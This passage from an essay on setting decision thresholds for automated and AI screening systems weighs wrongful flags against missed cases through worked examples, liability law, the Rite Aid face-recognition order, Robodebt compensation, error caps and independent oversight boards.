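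The claim that terrorists created the danger is weakest when the army has misidentified its target. In a letter printed with Avineri's, the political scientist Zeev Sternhell wrote that two tank shells hit the home of a Gaza doctor, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, in January 2009, killing three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry said troops had suspected that figures in the house were guiding sniper fire. According to Sternhell, the ministry did not contradict the doctor's statement that there were no militants in the building. If the doctor was right, no terrorist was hiding behind this family. Fighters who dress as civilians make such mistakes more likely and deserve some of the blame, but the deaths are no less of a loss.

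If a soldier's safety always came first, k would be zero whenever a soldier was in danger, and the slightest chance of a spotter at the window would justify firing. Kasher and Yadlin avoid this by also requiring the army to minimise harm to bystanders and keep it proportionate, but they don't give that harm a numerical weight. Margalit and Walzer's position implies a k of at least 1.

The dispute matters less for many AI-assisted strikes than for fighting on the ground. Checking the Minab school before the war would have put no soldier in danger, so even an army that put its soldiers' safety first had no reason to skip the check.

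### One threshold, three weights

Suppose wrongly blocking a remittance does £100 of harm to the family waiting for it, and letting a criminal payment through does £300 of harm in the bank's own country.

| k | Threshold | Honest payments blocked per criminal one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 6 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.5 |

Now suppose the bank has 10,000 payments with scores spread evenly between 0 and 50%. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 lets through about 2,140 more, 1,720 honest and 420 criminal. That spares families about £172,000 of harm and costs the public about £126,000. Raising k from 1 to 2 lets through another 3,000, sparing families £202,500 and costing the public £292,500. Anyone who favours a k of 2 must think avoiding doing harm is worth a net loss of £90,000, unless the families are so poor that £100 means far more to them than to the public.

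A k of 0.5 is the hardest to defend, because none of these arguments shows that the same loss is smaller in Mogadishu than in London. The bank could reach the same 14% threshold by counting harm to compatriots double, but it would have to explain why protecting them justifies harming a family that gets little or nothing in return.

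## Liability, error caps and outside approval

A bank may have a duty to count a Somali family's loss in full but no practical reason to do so. Courts and governments can supply one by making a deployer pay for its false alarms, limiting how many it causes, or letting someone else choose the threshold.

### Paying for every error, or only for carelessness

Accident law has two main rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in 1980 and showed that either can produce the right amount of care.

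If 1,000 cases have calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a false alarm costs 50 and a miss costs 100, a deployer that pays only for misses keeps its bill lowest by flagging every case, which causes 500 false alarms. Under strict liability, it pays for both kinds of error, and its bill is lowest when it flags cases scoring above 0.33. That threshold produces 222 false alarms, costing about 11,100, and 56 misses, costing about 5,600.

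Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the court considers any threshold below 0.33 careless. At 0.33 the deployer pays only the 5,600 for its misses. If it sets the threshold any lower, it must also pay for its false alarms, and its bill roughly triples. It therefore chooses 0.33 again, but the 222 people it wrongly flags receive no compensation.

A negligence rule works only if the court picks the right standard. If the court accepted a threshold of 0.1 because other firms used it, the deployer would use it too and cause 405 false alarms. Shavell also pointed out that negligence doesn't limit how much of a risky activity people do. A police force with a reasonable threshold would pay nothing for its false matches, however many searches it ran, whereas under strict liability each search would add to the damages it could expect to pay.

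Under strict liability, a deployer that pays for every false alarm but doesn't bear the full cost of its misses would set its threshold too high. Lawmakers applying strict liability to banks would also have to allow for the fines that already push banks to report too many customers.

### Why most victims never collect

Liability raises k only if victims collect damages. If one victim in ten recovers the full loss, the deployer expects to pay 5 for each false alarm instead of 50, so k is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.048. Courts could correct this by awarding each successful claimant ten times the loss, but that works only if some victims sue.

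Few people would hire a lawyer over a £100 loss from a blocked payment, and bank customers can't challenge a suspicion report they don't know about. Wrongful arrests involving face recognition are more visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail. Another, Robert Williams, sued Detroit, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on face recognition alone. Liability worked in his case, but the settlement came more than four years after his arrest.

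Other victims can't sue because US law gives banks immunity for filing suspicious activity reports and platforms immunity for removing posts in good faith. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for injuries its employees negligently cause, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime, so it would not help the families in Minab.

A deployer may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. If a start-up worth $10 million does $100 million of harm, it can lose at most a tenth of what its victims lose. Shavell called such firms judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could help, provided insurers charged deployers more for setting reckless thresholds.

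### Dividing liability between makers and users

When a police force acts on a bad match, a court could hold the force or the software's maker liable. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a maker that chooses how accurate its software is, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much thought to give each decision. If users know how accurate the software is, making them fully liable is best. They will pay less for software that exposes them to lawsuits, so the maker has a reason to improve it. If users trust the software too much, they think too little about their decisions, and the maker can profit from their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Shifting some liability to the maker can then reduce both problems.

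*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes instead that buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. In the model, only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. Making the operator liable is worthwhile only if it leads the operator to check the AI's output. Once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, the developer should be liable instead. Better technology can also do harm by leading operators to stop checking when they still should.

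Obidzinski and Oytana's examples are doctors, lawyers and engineers, but police officers reviewing a face match also have to decide how carefully to check. The officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury had compared the pictures and still accepted the match. If the officers trusted the software too much, Obidzinski and Oytana's argument for making its maker share the cost applies. Neither model helps people who never learn of the error, because they can't sue either company.

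Even a victim who sues may lose because nobody was negligent. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that users often can't foresee an AI's errors, because the software finds patterns that people can't. Users also have limited ability to supervise the software, and it can introduce new security flaws and spread injuries unevenly among groups. Under negligence law, people aren't liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care. Selbst fears that errors will become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" and that victims will regularly lose.

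Thresholds partly answer this argument, because after proper testing a shop can predict roughly how many customers it will wrongly accuse, even if it can't predict which ones. A court could treat the choice of threshold as the careless act, as long as the victim could get the test results. Selbst likewise calls for laws requiring AI to be transparent and interpretable. Tort law compensates people for private wrongs, and Selbst lists lending, retail and policing among the uses it does not regulate. People like Williams can still sue the police for violating their constitutional rights.

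### What the new EU rules cover

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their case. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as introducing a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively hard.

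The directive will help few victims of false alarms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough for a claim. A family waiting for a blocked remittance would usually get nothing, and a man held overnight would have to show that the experience had injured him. The deployer, not the manufacturer, also usually sets the threshold, and face-recognition software that works as its maker promised isn't obviously defective just because a shop set the threshold too low. Victims can still sue the shop under national law, but without the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have given them.

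### Rite Aid's false matches

Regulators can act for people who would never sue. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected thieves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, sued the company. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid chose the alert threshold in consultation with its suppliers, and that the staff who received alerts generally couldn't see the match scores (FTC, 2023).

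An internal Rite Aid presentation in favor of more face recognition listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". That risk covers harm to the company's reputation and sales, but not the distress of a customer whom staff wrongly accused, so the presentation is unusually direct evidence of a low k.

Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches. A photo that staff uploaded in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts in under three months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff at another shop searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Elsewhere, staff called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture of someone staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where White people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of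 all Rite Aid shops.

Rite Aid could not have calculated its error rate, because between December 2019 and July 2020 its staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. In the contract, its first supplier had disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, bans the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms it built from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance, the company must test the system under realistic conditions and measure its errors for different groups. It must also tell people when it acts against them because of an alert. If they complain, it has seven days to acknowledge the complaint and another 30 to answer it.

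The order sets no maximum error rate. Rite Aid may use a system only if scientific evidence shows that its results are "likely to be accurate", and must stop using it if errors create a risk of substantial harm that the company can't promptly remove. Read literally, the first test might allow a system whose alerts were right 51% of the time, and the second would rule out almost any system that led staff to confront strangers.

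The settlement included no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. So the girl's mother, who had missed work because her daughter was so upset, got no compensation from the settlement. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology three years earlier. The court approved the settlement in February 2024, and the company's last 89 shops closed in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The order may still have made other retailers more careful, though they also learned that Rite Aid had kept the system for eight years and paid no penalty.

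### Robodebt's late compensation

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slowly compensation can arrive even when the deployer can afford it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system that did not involve AI to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year, and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and correctly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated. The government then expected the person to prove that they owed nothing.

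The robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom went without food or took their own lives. In LSJ's *Historic 475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*, the attorney-general quotes a Royal Commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". Acting on an off chance amounts to setting the threshold for an accusation close to zero.

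The government refunded most of the money in late 2020. In 2022 it paid a further A$112 million under a first settlement, calculated much like interest on the amounts people had repaid, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. SBS notes that this settlement was reached without information the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a court approved a second settlement, worth a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm administering the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after robodebt began. Legal and administrative costs could add another A$73.5 million.

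Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That might deter a future government, but the one that ran the scheme lost office in 2022, so its successor had to pay for the second settlement. The victims also had advantages most outsiders lack. They lived in the deployer's own country, received letters about their supposed debts, and were numerous enough to bring a class action.

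### A fixed ceiling on false alarms

A regulator could prevent some of this harm by setting a maximum false-positive rate. The deployer would then catch as many real cases as it could within that limit. Nobody would have to put a price on a night in a cell, and an inspector could use a laboratory test to check compliance.

The effect of an error cap depends on which measure it limits. The system that screened 100,000 people in the first section had a false-positive rate of 1%, so it would meet a 1% cap even though about 91% of its flags were wrong. A minimum precision requirement would rule out that system, but would allow many more false alarms where real cases are common. A cap on the overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. British police could have met a 3% cap at a threshold of 0.8, where the laboratory's overall rate was 2.7%, even though the rate for Black women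 was 9.9%.

A separate cap for each group would fix that, but rules about groups can have side effects. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models medical software whose accuracy costs more to improve for disadvantaged patients. If the law requires equal accuracy, the developer may make the software much worse for the advantaged group and only slightly better for the disadvantaged one, and both groups can end up worse off. Making doctors liable for the errors of unequal software can also backfire, because they may use it less for disadvantaged patients. At higher levels of liability, the developer has enough reason to improve the software, and doctors use it more again. A cap on false alarms is easier to meet than a requirement for equal accuracy because the deployer can raise the threshold for the affected group, but the system would then miss more real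 cases in that group.

A single cap on false positives also doesn't reflect how much harm a miss would do. A cap that suits a search for shoplifters would be far too strict for a search for bombs in luggage.

### Letting an outside body decide

An independent body could avoid that problem by setting a threshold for each use. The case for such a body is that the people who control AI risks are seldom those who suffer most from them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, but considered developers and governance bodies, such as regulators, most responsible for addressing the risks.

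US rules require a review board to approve the risks to volunteers in federally funded medical studies, and at least one member must have no other connection with the institution. A similar board for AI thresholds could ask a shop how many people it expected to accuse wrongly, and withhold approval until the number was acceptable.

If the police chose the board's members and supplied all its information, the board might approve whatever they proposed. But a board that answered only to people at risk of false alarms might give too little weight to misses, so the board would need to represent burglary victims as well as people with custody photos. Medical review boards have a related problem, since people blame them when a volunteer dies but rarely when a delay keeps a good treatment from patients.

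Foreigners are harder to represent. Somalis have no vote in Britain, and the watchdog the British government plans for police face recognition would not set banks' thresholds. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a foreign user's post, but it can only recommend that Meta change the threshold. A board could appoint an advocate for people abroad. The Pentagon cut its own civilian-harm staff, so it would be wise to give the advocate a budget that the deployer doesn't control.

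### Notice and appeal

Telling people they have been flagged and letting them appeal can make each error less harmful. If quick correction reduces that harm, F, from 50 to 10, the right threshold for a deployer that counts all harms falls from 33% to 9%. A good appeal system can therefore justify flagging more people. Appeals also create a record of errors and take staff time, so the deployer bears some of the cost of its errors.

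But a bank that suspects a customer of money laundering can't tell them without warning a possible criminal, and people killed by a missile strike can't appeal. People who do appeal may win without changing anything for others. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several Robodebt cases that debts based on averaged income had no legal basis. The government did not challenge the rulings but kept using the method on other people until 2019.

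Appeals would protect more people if the deployer had to act on the pattern of errors they revealed. For example, the law could require the deployer to raise its threshold or suspend the system once a fifth of appeals succeeded. The Rite Aid order sets a similar but narrower rule for any future biometric system, requiring the company to remove a stored image that has produced two or more inaccurate results.

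### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Apart from quicker correction, these measures mostly protect people by raising the threshold, which lets more real cases through and may also increase how many occur. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued that courts choosing a standard of evidence should consider how it affects people's behavior beforehand, as well as how likely the defendant is to be guilty. A stricter standard makes harmful acts more attractive because more of those who commit them escape, while a looser one discourages innocent acts that might look suspicious.

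Suppose 1,000 people are considering fraud, their possible gains are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and the penalty is £1,000. If a bank catches 80% of fraudsters, fraud is worthwhile only for the 200 people who would gain more than £800, and 40 of them escape. If a higher threshold reduces detection to 60%, fraud becomes worthwhile for 400 people, and 160 escape. Because the basic cost rule treats behaviour as fixed, it would still be based on 200 fraudsters and would count only 80 escapes.

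The victims of these frauds may also be outsiders. A pensioner in Ghana who loses her savings to a fraudster with a London account has no more say in the bank's threshold than a mother in Mogadishu. If the law allowed it, the bank could restore the original deterrence by raising the penalty to about £1,333, but innocent customers punished by mistake would also suffer more.

A lower threshold doesn't always deter more fraud. In Penn and Patty's model, people gain little from honesty if the system flags honest people almost as often as fraudsters. A higher threshold would also reduce the other harm Kaplow described, for instance by making migrants less afraid to send money through a bank.

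The deterrence a deployer loses depends on how many real cases it stops catching. In the British laboratory test, raising the face-match threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 reduced the share of true matches found by less than two percentage points. Few burglars would change their plans over a difference that small, though the loss would be larger with blurred images.
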